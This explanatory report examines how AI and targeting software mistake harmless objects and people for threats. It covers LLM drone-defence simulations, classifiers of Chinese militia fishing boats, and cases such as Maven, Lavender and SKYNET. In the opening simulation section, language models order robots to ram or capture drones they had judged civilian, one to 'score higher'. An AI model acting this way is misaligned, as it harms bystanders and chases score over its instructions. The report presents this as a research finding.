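Unlike the classifiers above, large language models that accept images are trained on an enormous range of pictures and text, so they may recognize a consumer drone that no military dataset contains. They can also express uncertainty in words. Two 2026 simulations from overlapping teams at the Rochester Institute of Technology tested how such models treat harmless objects while defending an area. The teams used the released models without further training for the task.

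Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, put a language model in command of four defending robots. In each game, one to four objects approached, at least one of them an attack drone. Each object had a 70% chance of being an attack drone, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian quadcopter. The model received each detected object's position, velocity and picture. Every 3 or 5 simulated seconds, it ordered each robot to guard, scout, ram a target or join another robot in capturing one. The researchers told the model in its prompt that civilian drones were harmless and could look very similar to attack drones, and that engaging them wasted effort.

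Three small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, each played 80 games. Across all 240 games, they sent robots after a bird at most once. Each model sent robots after civilian drones dozens of times or more, and Gemini had the highest count at 134. These figures count orders, not hits, and a model could send robots after the same drone many times. The expected number of civilian drones in 80 games was only about 25, so Gemini must have targeted many of them repeatedly. Birds were just as common as civilian drones, so frequency does not explain the difference. Acharya and colleagues attribute it to shape, since the bird had a winged outline and the civilian drone had the same general shape as the attack drone.

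Models gave some of these orders after correctly identifying a drone as civilian. Claude wrote that one drone's colors were "inconsistent with antagonistic drones" but ordered a robot to ram it "to resolve the ambiguity". Gemini described another as apparently civilian and ordered its capture to "score higher". These written reasons may not reveal how the models reached their decisions.

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, penalized such mistakes more heavily by removing any defender that collided with a harmless object from the game. Four defenders faced four intruders, one bird and two civilian drones for up to 40 seconds. The bird and civilian drones also flew toward the defended area, at up to the intruders' top speed, so movement alone did not distinguish them from intruders. Three teams used a low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and two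 used GPT-6.1 Sol, which Ullah and colleagues call near-frontier. In some teams, one model commanded all the defenders, while in the others each defender had its own model and bid for targets in an auction. Each team played five runs.

| Team | Model | Defenders lost to harmless objects (of 20) | Intruders destroyed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, model has little control over bids | Low-cost | 4 | 10 |
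| Single commander | Low-cost | 5 | 9 |
| Auction, model has wide control over bids | Low-cost | 3 | 9 |
| Auction, model has wide control over bids | Near-frontier | 0 | 20 |
| Single commander | Near-frontier | 0 | 14 |

Civilian drones accounted for 11 of the 12 losses. The rules partly explain the result for the team with little control, because its models could lower a target's priority but could not drop the target. However, the models lowered the priority of civilian drones in only 12% of their answers, so most of the errors began with a wrong judgment.

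The near-frontier model's teams destroyed at least as many intruders as any low-cost team, so the model was not simply more reluctant to attack. The two commander teams allow a rough comparison of sensitivity (d′). The low-cost commander assigned a defender in 62% of its decisions about intruders and 42% of its decisions about civilian drones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The near-frontier commander did so in 84% and 1%, for a d′ of about 3.4. These values are approximate because the same object appears in many decisions and a commander may leave an intruder alone when no defender can reach it in time.

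The near-frontier model's perfect record also rests on only ten runs. If the model had a one in four chance of losing a defender to a harmless object in each run, it would still complete all ten without a loss about 6% of the time. Those runs used only three pictures of civilian drones.

Both simulations are very simple. The robots move in a flat arena, and their sensors detect everything within view without error. The pictures are clear reference photographs that look the same at any distance and from any angle. Ullah and colleagues paused the game while the models answered. The near-frontier commander typically took 5.7 seconds, which is a long time in a 40-second attack. On average, more than half of the approaching objects were hostile, and no people were at risk. Both teams describe their work as a benchmark rather than a system ready for use.

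The civilian drones were also easier to classify than the fisherman because their pictures contained evidence of what they were, such as the absence of a weapon, and the stronger model could use it. A picture of a fisherman racing toward a warship may show only a man steering an open boat. Disguise can cause the opposite error. When Ullah and colleagues showed the intruders as drones built from stuffed birds, the near-frontier model did not pursue them in about 60% of its decisions.

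## Can software tell a fishing boat from a militia boat?

A boat in China's maritime militia may be a real fishing boat with a real fishing crew, so a better camera cannot show what it is doing. By contrast, a close enough look would expose an attack drone built from a stuffed bird.

### Fishermen under orders

Civilians own most of the militia's boats, as O'Neil and Shats explain in *Silent Shadows* (2026), a report for the Institute for the Study of War. When the boats are not fishing, they may crowd a disputed reef, block a supply ship or watch a foreign navy for the state.

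*Maritime Militias* (Dobias, 2024) reports that China's National Defense Law puts the militia "under the command of military organs". The real chain of command can be looser. In 2016, about 230 fishing boats appeared near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. A Chinese scholar later said that local officials, not the navy, had trained and instructed the crews, and that one could call them militia "in a broad sense", according to *Xi Jinping's "People's War at Sea"*, a column from the Japanese research institute RIPS.

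Some crews in the South China Sea serve full time on large steel-hulled vessels with water cannons. Others sail with the Spratly Backbone Fishing Fleet, which the state pays to spend at least 280 days a year around the disputed Spratly Islands. Some boats can collect more than 24,000 yuan (about $3,500) a day for staying in disputed areas, so their owners profit without catching any fish, according to The Economist (2026). Temporary work has paid much less. Fishermen the government hired to escort an oil rig in 2014 complained about a daily allowance of 500 to 800 yuan.

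The East China Sea militia works more like a military reserve. *Fishermen Until Mobilized* (Powell, 2026) describes commercial fishermen, mostly from Zhejiang Province, whom provincial authorities periodically call up. One of them told the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, "I am a militiaman. If I'm given the order, I'll set sail."

Estimates of the militia's size vary widely. The Japanese column cites an American professor's figure of 20,000 boats for 2020 and a Japanese official's figure of about 120 militia boats that appeared in the East China Sea in 2022. Both could be right if the professor counted boats that can be called up and the official counted boats on duty. Suppose that 20,000 boats belong to the militia and 400 are on duty today. A navy with a perfect membership list would be wrong about 98% of the boats on it if it assumed that they were all on duty. A correct label therefore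 has to specify when a boat is on duty, as well as identify the boat.

A boat's name and position may not reveal its task. In August 2026 a surveillance plane from the Taiwanese company Apex Aviation found the Minfudingyu 07902 off Taiwan's east coast. Apex identified it as a fishing boat that doubles as a militia vessel. A Chinese coast guard cutter and a research ship were within about ten nautical miles. A Taiwanese official called the boat part of a harassment drill, but Apex's security director said that one sighting could not show what the three vessels were doing or whether they were working together (The Straits Times, *China militia boat spotted for first time off Taiwan's east coast*, 2026). Taiwan's coast guard sent a patrol boat to drive the fishing boat away, but in October it still called the boat a "suspected" militia boat (MarineLink, *China Militia Boats Expand 'Battlefield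 Prep', says Taiwan*, 2026).

A boat can also serve the state by fishing. SeaLight's *China's Fishing Fleet Off Vietnam* tracks about 100 Chinese boats that work within Vietnam's exclusive economic zone, where they need Vietnam's permission to fish. Most do seem to be fishing, and they come and go with the season and China's summer fishing ban. But a Chinese government vessel follows the same calendar without fishing, apparently as an escort. A program that must label each boat either "fishing" or "state task" cannot correctly label one that is doing both.

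Vietnam also has a large fishing militia, and the Japanese column cites a researcher who says that the Philippines has organized one too. Chinese journalists Ding and Xu (2026) claim in *GT reporters accompany CCG vessel to deconstruct Japanese ships' 'holiday-provocation' pattern* that the Japanese "fishing boats" near the Senkakus only look civilian and are part of a political performance. Chinese software for these waters would have to deal with the same ambiguity.

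### The CSIS classifier

CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm* describes an attempt to find militia boats from their tracks. The researchers first looked for vessels that had entered the zones of Chinese military drills around Taiwan, either on or around the dates of the drills or on days with unusually many Chinese military flights. Their 2024 data contained 11,895 identifiers, the numbers that AIS transmitters broadcast. Of these, 315 belonged to vessels that reported a Chinese flag and counted as fishing vessels.

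The researchers then divided the sea into squares one kilometer wide. Using data from Global Fishing Watch, an organization that maps fishing activity, they labeled the squares with exceptionally heavy fishing as hotspots. They counted a boat as suspicious if it met either of two rules.

| Rule | Time in drill zones, outside hotspots | Time in hotspots | Boats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | More than 30% | Less than 10% | 74 |
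| Hours | More than 2 hours | Less than 5% | 121 |
| Either rule | | | 128 |

The hours rule matters most, because 54 of the 128 boats met only that one. It requires just two hours in a drill zone, in which a boat traveling at 8 knots covers 16 nautical miles. The rules also appear to count time throughout 2024, although the drills lasted only a few days, so a fisherman could qualify by crossing a drill zone once, months after the warships had left. CSIS supports the rule with studies of loitering, but those studies set the minimum at three to four hours. The researchers had also selected the vessels because they had entered drill zones, so it is unsurprising that many spent two hours there.

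A different problem with the hotspot test is that it could miss real fishing. A square counts as a hotspot only if its fishing activity is more than two standard deviations above average, which would be about 2% of squares if activity followed a bell curve. A crew that works an ordinary fishing ground could spend almost no time in hotspots and appear to have hardly fished. Global Fishing Watch also estimates whether a boat is fishing at a given moment from changes in its speed and direction, and those estimates would have been a more direct test.

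CSIS next examined AIS behavior and found 87 vessels that had been silent for longer than average, 12 that were more than one standard deviation above the average, and 209 that had changed their broadcast name during or next to a silence. The first test would flag boats in any fleet, since some are always above average. If all 209 name-changers were among the 315 fishing boats, two thirds of the fleet had changed names. In that case, either most of the fleet was working for the state, or name changes are common enough among ordinary fishermen to be weak evidence.

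The researchers' best evidence concerns one suspect that used 11 identifiers. It changed its name more than 1,300 times in 2024, went silent about 998 times and spent most of its time in a drill zone, including during the October drill. CSIS thinks it was either one boat or a small fleet with a shared identity. If it was one boat, up to 11 of the 128 flags may refer to it. The researchers chose this case because it was unusually strange, which makes it weak evidence about the other boats on the list.

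Nobody checked the flags against boats known to belong to the militia or to have been on a state task, so the classifier's accuracy is unknown. The table shows what the 128 flags would mean under different assumptions. Each case generously assumes that the classifier caught every boat on a state task.

| Boats really on a state task (of 315) | False flags (of 128) | Harmless boats flagged |
|---|---|---|
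| 20 | 108 | 37% |
| 60 | 68 | 27% |
| 100 | 28 | 13% |

CSIS's counts fit all three rows equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe intent and call their thresholds a "first step", but they go much further than their data support when they call their findings "unambiguous" and describe the flagged vessels as "instruments of political warfare at sea".

The harm from these errors depends on how people use the list. CSIS suggests using it to decide where to send satellites and patrols, in which case 108 false positives would waste some flights. It also suggests publishing a blacklist and sanctioning owners and insurers, which could ruin an innocent fisherman. It adds that the data would be useful "targeting intelligence" in a war with China, when a false positive could get a fisherman killed.

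Chinese state media sometimes name militia boats, so researchers could partly check the classifier by measuring how many of those boats it flags. That would estimate its hit rate. It would not estimate the false-alarm rate, because China does not publish the names of most militia boats, and a boat missing from the news reports may still belong to the militia.

### Odd signals with ordinary causes

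Many boats send no AIS signal because they are not required to. International guidelines require AIS on passenger ships and on ships over 300 gross tons. According to the Japanese column, most militia boats in the East China Sea are around 150 gross tons, so the guidelines do not cover them or fishing boats of the same size.

Even when boats carry trackers, the equipment often fails to report. Conventional vessel-tracking systems on Chinese boats are online only 30% to 40% of the time, according to Dialogue Earth's *Can tech tackle unregistered fishing in Chinese waters*. The academy that supplied this figure developed a replacement system, so it had a reason to make the old equipment look bad. *The dynamics of the fishing fleet in China Seas*, a study of AIS data, also warns that reception problems can distort the data.

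Other crews switch off their transmitters to hide illegal fishing, not military activity. Zhang Hongzhou, a fisheries researcher writing for the Lowy Institute, points to China's "black ships", which fish without permits. Chinese authorities reportedly confiscated or banned about 30,000 of them in 2017. Giant clam poachers have the same motive. Even violence does not prove a military purpose. Time's *How China Dominates Domestic Fishing Waters Across the Globe* describes a Chinese squid boat that tried to ram an Argentine coast guard cutter during a chase. Many boats in its fleet turn off their transmitters and slip into Argentine waters to catch squid.

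Zhang also gives commercial reasons for anchoring at a reef for weeks without casting a net. Divers may be collecting sea cucumbers from small boats, the crew may be buying other fishermen's catch, or the owner may be there only to claim a fuel subsidy. Tying boats together is ambiguous too. Militia crews did this at Whitsun Reef in 2021, but a decade earlier, Chinese fishermen working illegally in the Yellow Sea had done it to keep the South Korean police from seizing their boats.

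Someone enters most AIS identity data by hand, so a blank owner field or a callsign of "123456" may only reflect carelessness. A false identity is harder to explain innocently. In September 2025, a signal named "Russian Warship 532" appeared off northern Taiwan and moved in step with a Chinese fishing boat, Min Shi Yu 07792. O'Neil and Shats conclude that the fishing boat was probably transmitting it. Another boat from the same fleet broadcast the identity of a law enforcement ship for weeks. An ordinary fisherman has little to gain from this, so these signals are much stronger evidence of a state task than silence is. They are still evidence of deception, which a crew can practice without attacking anyone.

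### Two thousand boats in a line

The most striking evidence of state direction came from boats that kept their transmitters on. Around Christmas 2025, Chinese fishing boats gathered in the East China Sea, about 300 kilometers northeast of Taiwan, and held two long parallel formations. Buckley, Chang and Chang Chien (2026) revealed this gathering and a second one, held in January, in The New York Times. The Economist, citing the tracking company ingeniSPACE, counts five such gatherings in less than six months. Four are listed below, with the range of published figures.

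| Date | Boats | Shape | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around December 25, 2025 | Over 1,000 to about 2,000 | Two parallel L shapes, each 400 to 470 km long | From over 12 to about 30 hours |
| Around January 11, 2026 | About 1,000 to 1,400 | Rough rectangle, over 320 km long | More than a day |
| Late March 2026 | About 1,200 | Two parallel lines | About 30 hours |
| April 3, 2026 | More than 600 | Straight line | At least 18 hours |

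The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Fishing Boats Assembled in Vast Formation Near Taiwan* (2026) puts the December count at 1,700. The counts probably differ because analysts used different time windows and definitions of a fishing boat. Buckley and colleagues, for example, counted any vessel that broadcast a position near the formation within 24 hours and either had a name typical of Chinese fishing boats or was a Chinese-flagged fishing vessel.

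Analysts gave several reasons for ruling out fishing. The boats held nearly still, whereas fishing boats usually loop or go back and forth. In *Honored to be Quoted in New York Times* (Erickson, 2026), a professor at the US Naval War College argues that trawlers would not risk tangling their gear and competing for fish by working so close together. CP24's *Thousands of Chinese boats mass at sea, raising questions* reports that some boats in December were 500 meters apart and stayed for about 30 hours in near gale-force winds. Mark Douglas, an analyst at the tracking company Starboard, found that boats had returned to port in bad weather in the previous two years. Thomas Shugart, a former US submarine officer, knew of no company that controls so many fishing boats.

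Chinese state media call the gatherings normal commercial activity. Global Times' *Japan's jitters over Chinese fishing vessels reveal a guilty mind* (2026) argues that fishermen traditionally travel in groups after the summer fishing ban to reduce risks and share information, and that "neat formations" do not make them militiamen. That custom may explain the August departures the editorial defends, but the formations took place between December and April.

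Independent fisheries experts made better objections. David Kroodsma, chief scientist of Global Fishing Watch, told AFP in a report carried by CP24 that lines of boats in this region usually form along a boundary they are not allowed to cross. In SeafoodSource's *Fisheries expert questions data suggesting Chinese trawlers engaged in military exercises*, researcher Xuefei Shi applies this idea to the formations. The largest cluster lay at the edge of the Zhoushan fishing zone, on the route that largehead hairtail, a type of fish, follow from December to February. Chinese licenses and South Korean enforcement could have stopped the boats at that edge. Shi also objects that newspaper maps used oversized dots, which made scattered boats look like a solid wall.

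Shi's explanation accounts for a line, but little else. Hairtail migrate every winter, so Douglas's earlier data should show similar gatherings, but they do not. The migration also ends before the formations of late March and April. Large dots can make a line on a map look denser than it is, but they do not affect the number of boats or the measured distance between them. Powell adds that Asahi Shimbun interviewed militia fishermen who had joined the formations. State direction is therefore by far the most likely explanation, although Beijing had not commented publicly by March.

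That conclusion applies to the gathering as a whole. According to The Economist, many ordinary boats probably joined the formal militia, because the formations were far larger than any seen before. Software that labeled every boat in the line "militia" could mislabel hundreds of crews even if it was right about the gathering. A detector that relied on AIS silence might have missed the gathering.

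### From coordination to attack

Strong evidence that someone is directing the boats is only weak evidence that the boats are about to attack. Suppose that out of 1,000 days with many boats at sea, 979 have only ordinary fishing, 20 have a state exercise and one has the start of an attack, and that a mass formation appears on one in 1,000 ordinary days but on half of the days with an exercise or an attack. When a mass formation appears, there is then about a 91% chance that someone is directing the boats, but only about a 4% chance that an attack is starting.

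| Explanation | Probability before | Probability after seeing a formation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fishing | 97.9% | 8.5% |
| Exercise | 2.0% | 87.1% |
| Attack | 0.1% | 4.4% |

The formation raises the probability that a state is directing the boats from about 2% to 91%, and the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 4.4%. An exercise remains 20 times as likely as an attack because boats would form the same lines for both. Telling the two apart would require other evidence, such as troops boarding landing ships. The formation is a good reason to watch the boats closely, but not to treat them as attackers. All the formations so far have ended without an attack.

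Repeated exercises can also hide a real attack. If the number of exercise days in the example rose from 20 to 60, the probability that an attack follows a formation would fall from 4.4% to 1.6%, even though the overall likelihood of an attack would be unchanged. O'Neil and Shats describe a similar effect in the air. Chinese military flights near Taiwan became so frequent that in March 2021 Taiwan stopped sending up jets in response to every one.

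A warship's crew has the narrower task of judging whether a particular boat is about to use force against the ship. Most of the wartime roles that analysts imagine for militia boats do not involve firing on anyone. The boats could obstruct shipping lanes, report on a fleet's movements or fill radar screens with false targets. Dobias also mentions laying mines, which would make a boat dangerous even without a fast approach. A boat that looks like a fishing boat may also be armed. In December 2001, the Japan Coast Guard fought a North Korean spy ship that looked like a fishing boat, could reach 33 knots and carried rocket-propelled grenades and a portable anti-aircraft missile.

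### What the disguise is worth

A navy that fires only on very strong evidence gives its opponents a reason to look like civilians. The Economist quotes a 2014 article in a Chinese defense journal that praised the militia for its "disguised identities" and knowledge of the sea. The disguise also lets officials blame a clash on patriotic fishermen who acted on their own.

Dobias describes how a few trawlers could use this restraint to delay a supply convoy without using weapons. They spread out across a strait, start fishing and ignore the radio. The convoy can wait for hours or days, or push through and risk a collision or nets in its propellers. It could also open fire, but then it would have to deal with wrecks and survivors in the channel while Chinese media broadcast pictures of dead fishermen.

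Lowering the threshold for calling a boat hostile shifts danger onto real fishermen, since most of the extra alarms are false where attackers are rare. It also catches more impostors, which ordinarily makes a disguise less useful. This effect is weaker with a militia, because the state behind it can gain from a mistaken shooting. Dobias thinks China might be willing to sacrifice militia boats to win public opinion. A state can also gain when the dead are not militia members. In February 2024, a Chinese boat without a name, home port or papers capsized near Taiwan's Kinmen Islands after colliding with a Taiwanese coast guard boat that was chasing it, and two fishermen died. China responded with regular coast guard patrols in Kinmen's restricted waters, ostensibly to protect its fishermen. O'Neil and Shats warn that disguised boats could serve as a "tripwire" for similar moves elsewhere. The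 gunfire that killed a fisherman off Dubai in 2012 could have had much larger consequences if his government had been looking for a grievance.

The crews have less to gain. One captain in Zhoushan told The Economist that a war would be a disaster for business and that he would help only if the authorities demanded it. Fear of being shot might keep some fishermen in port, but it would deter those with no connection to the militia just as much.

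Commanders can avoid part of the dilemma by judging what a boat is doing instead of whom it belongs to. In 2009, two Chinese trawlers tried to snag the towed sonar of the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable with hooked poles, then stopped in front of it and dropped wood in its path. The American crew could see that the trawlers were obstructing the ship without knowing whether the fishermen were militia. Ten years later, the head of the US Navy warned his Chinese counterpart that the US Navy would respond to aggressive acts by militia boats as if they were part of the armed forces. Because the warning was about aggressive acts, it doesn't settle whether militia membership alone makes a boat a lawful target.

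Software could follow the same principle by separately estimating whether a boat belongs to the militia, whether it is on a task now, and whether it is about to use force. A single "militia" label doesn't show how much these estimates differ. For example, a boat could have a 90% chance of belonging to the militia, a 20% chance of being on a task if it belongs, and a 1% chance of being about to use force if it is on a task. The chance that it is a militia boat about to use force would then be about 0.2%, but a screen that showed only the first estimate would display 90%.

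## What is known about the mistakes of AI targeting systems in use?

Outsiders know far less about targeting software in use than about laboratory models and simulations. Nearly all the public evidence comes from journalists, leaked documents and a few military reviews. It points to several kinds of error: software can detect something that is not there, people can misread what a real object is doing, and the data can be years out of date. Commanders can also know roughly how often a system is wrong and choose to use it anyway.

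### The van at Barisha

The best-known American program is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it.

On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at his compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software picked out a van that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The van was carrying Barakat Ahmad Barakat and two friends. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right hand. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through a book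 by the journalist Katrina Manson.

The van was there, so the software made no detection error, but people decided that the van was hostile. General Kenneth McKenzie, who later had to explain the Kabul strike, said that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examines a censored Pentagon report that shows little evidence of hostile intent. The van approached an intersection where US forces had just been fighting and turned onto the road to the compound, with American troops about 344 meters ahead. It drove another 165 meters before an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 meters in front of it. It was night and the road was unlit. At 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

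The Pentagon report treats the failure to stop as a sign of a threat, but hardly any harmless driver could have stopped in that time, so it was almost worthless as evidence. The other evidence was no better. A pilot thought explosions after the first hit meant there were weapons on board, but the report could not establish what had exploded. Officials dropped an early claim that someone in the van had fired at the helicopters. An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters, but U.S. Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

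Central Command nevertheless rejected Barakat's claim in 2020. It called the use of force necessary and proportionate and said it "turned lethal after warnings were not heeded". The reviewers apparently never contacted him. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reports that Central Command then opened a second review, meant to settle whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results. Barakat's lawyers have receipts showing he took olives to a press in the days before the raid. This supports his account but does not prove what he was doing that night.

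The case shows how a better detector can lead to more false alarms. Suppose 100 harmless vehicles pass near raids like this one. If troops notice 50 of them and mistake one in ten for an attacker, they make five false alarms. If software lets them notice 90, they make nine, although their judgment is no worse. They would also notice more real attackers, so the software might still be worth having, but it doesn't help them tell attackers from harmless vehicles.

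### Somalia before and after Maven

The first version of Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. It analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, says that early versions mistook clouds for school buses and trees for people. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the special operations team found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor later persuaded the team to try again, and during a live raid an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom analysts had missed, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

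Those were detection errors. Mistaking a tree for a person wastes an analyst's time, but such mistakes don't show how often the Americans mistook a herder for a fighter.

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven arrived. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is the second divided by the first.

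| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

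The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement there of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike even without Maven. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* notes that the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, so the rules also changed during the period before Maven.

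The larger problem is that strikes after December 2017 did not necessarily use AI. The operators had unplugged the software for part of that time, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Suppose Maven contributed to 15 of the 153 strikes and doubled the civilian deaths in each. That would add about six deaths, far too few to distinguish from the effect of the new rules. If Maven had instead halved the deaths in those strikes, the reduction would also be undetectable. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven made strikes safer, but these figures are not evidence that it made them more dangerous. A useful comparison would need strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and against similar targets.

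The counts are also disputed. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries bomb Somalia, so Airwars may attribute some of the other countries' strikes to the United States. The official American count, however, was implausibly low. According to The Intercept (2020), U.S. Africa Command still maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids had killed two civilians, a woman and a child in April 2018, while Airwars' upper estimate was well over 100. The Intercept (2023) later investigated what appears to be the same strike and found that the Americans had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man, but it did not attribute the mistake to software.

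One Maven team member claimed that using AI to analyze drone feeds would have saved the ten people killed in a 2021 strike in Kabul, which did not use Maven. A good detector might have spotted the child whom nobody noticed on the video, but it could not have shown that the containers in the car's trunk held water.

### Scores from phone records

Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people in Gaza, bases its scores partly on behavior, including how a person communicates. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had checked several hundred of the people Lavender flagged and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then approved the system for wide use, knowing that about one flag in ten was wrong.

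The officers said that some of the other tenth were police officers, civil defense workers or relatives of fighters, whose communication patterns resembled those of fighters. These were errors in reading behavior. A fighter's brother, for example, calls many of the people the fighter calls. Others had the same name and nickname as a fighter, or used a phone that had once belonged to one. In the phone cases, the system may have read the pattern correctly but attached it to the wrong man.

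At one stage Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the 10% figure held for all of them, about 3,700 were errors. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million residents, so an army could truthfully report a false-alarm rate below 0.2% even if one in ten people on its list did not belong there.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must verify each target independently. Abraham's sources described the checking very differently, and one said he spent 20 seconds on each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Relying on later reporting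 by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, they emphasize the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which they think reflected Israel's rules of engagement.

Both accounts could be partly right. A commander sets the confidence level before an analyst sees the name, so a low level and a hasty check could both have contributed to the mistakes. One of Abraham's sources also said that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. If the reported 10% error rate is roughly right, the software's mistakes came from how it interpreted communication patterns, but people decided to bomb targets from a list with that many mistakes.

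SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program, searched the records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan for al-Qaeda's couriers. It scored phones by their owners' travel and calls, according to slides from 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2015. One of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants. Reporters who cover militants travel to the same cities as couriers and contact some of the same people, so their phone records can look similar even though the reporters are harmless. Zaidan's published interviews would have explained the resemblance.

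The slides are unusual because they include a false-alarm rate. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the best version wrongly flagged 0.008% of other people. Applied to 55 million phones, that is 4,400 people. If 200 of the phones belonged to couriers, the program would find 100 of them, and only about 2% of its flags would be correct. That list of 4,500 phones could be a reasonable place to begin an investigation, but it would be a terrible list of targets. The developers had only seven known couriers to work with, so the estimate that the program missed half of them is very rough. No public document shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike.

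### A school on an old map

None of this applies to the deadliest recent case, a Tomahawk missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its building had been inside the base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

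A preliminary military inquiry found that the cause was probably outdated intelligence, according to the introduction to an NPR interview with Manson that Stealth Edit Watch reproduces. If the inquiry is right, the building was on a target list because of what it had been a decade earlier, regardless of how anyone there behaved. In that case, changing the threshold for hostile behavior would not have protected the children, but a recent photograph might have.

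Whether AI played any part is unconfirmed. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* criticizes the public debate for focusing on whether the chatbot Claude had chosen the school, and says the targeting ran on Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if the target passed through Maven, because software that accurately displays an old record has not malfunctioned, though it would still matter whether the display showed how old the record was.

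### The missing error rates

The US military may not be able to say afterward whether AI was involved in a strike. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped find them. One missile hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing next to it. The military accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

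Central Command said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, infers that the military keeps no record of how it selected the target. The records may also exist but not have been connected to the inquiry into Al-Rawi's death. Either way, the case isn't evidence for or against the software. Al-Rawi may have been a bystander killed by a missile aimed at the right car, in which case nobody misidentified him.

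Better records are technically possible. The agency that runs Maven's computer vision now puts a standard notice on intelligence products that AI generated, and people involved with Maven told Manson that the system's data carry tags that investigators could follow. But Airwars has read hundreds of American reviews of civilian deaths and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

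The US military is publishing less about civilian harm. Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and has since announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. The Pentagon still reports some deaths to Congress. In 2026 it accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Zahn (2026) finds in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the same year's accounting leaves out dozens of victims.

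Even a complete count of the dead would not give a false-alarm rate. It would mix bystanders such as al-Rawi with people someone took for attackers, and, like the record of mistaken shootings, it would leave out the harmless people nobody attacked. No military publishes false-alarm rates for civilians. The closest public figure is SKYNET's 0.008%, which came from a leak.

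## Do human operators catch the machine's false alarms?

Armed forces that use targeting software usually say that a person checks its output before anyone fires. That check failed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets. The Patriot is an American air-defense system whose computer tracks and classifies objects on radar.

### A jet that looked like a missile

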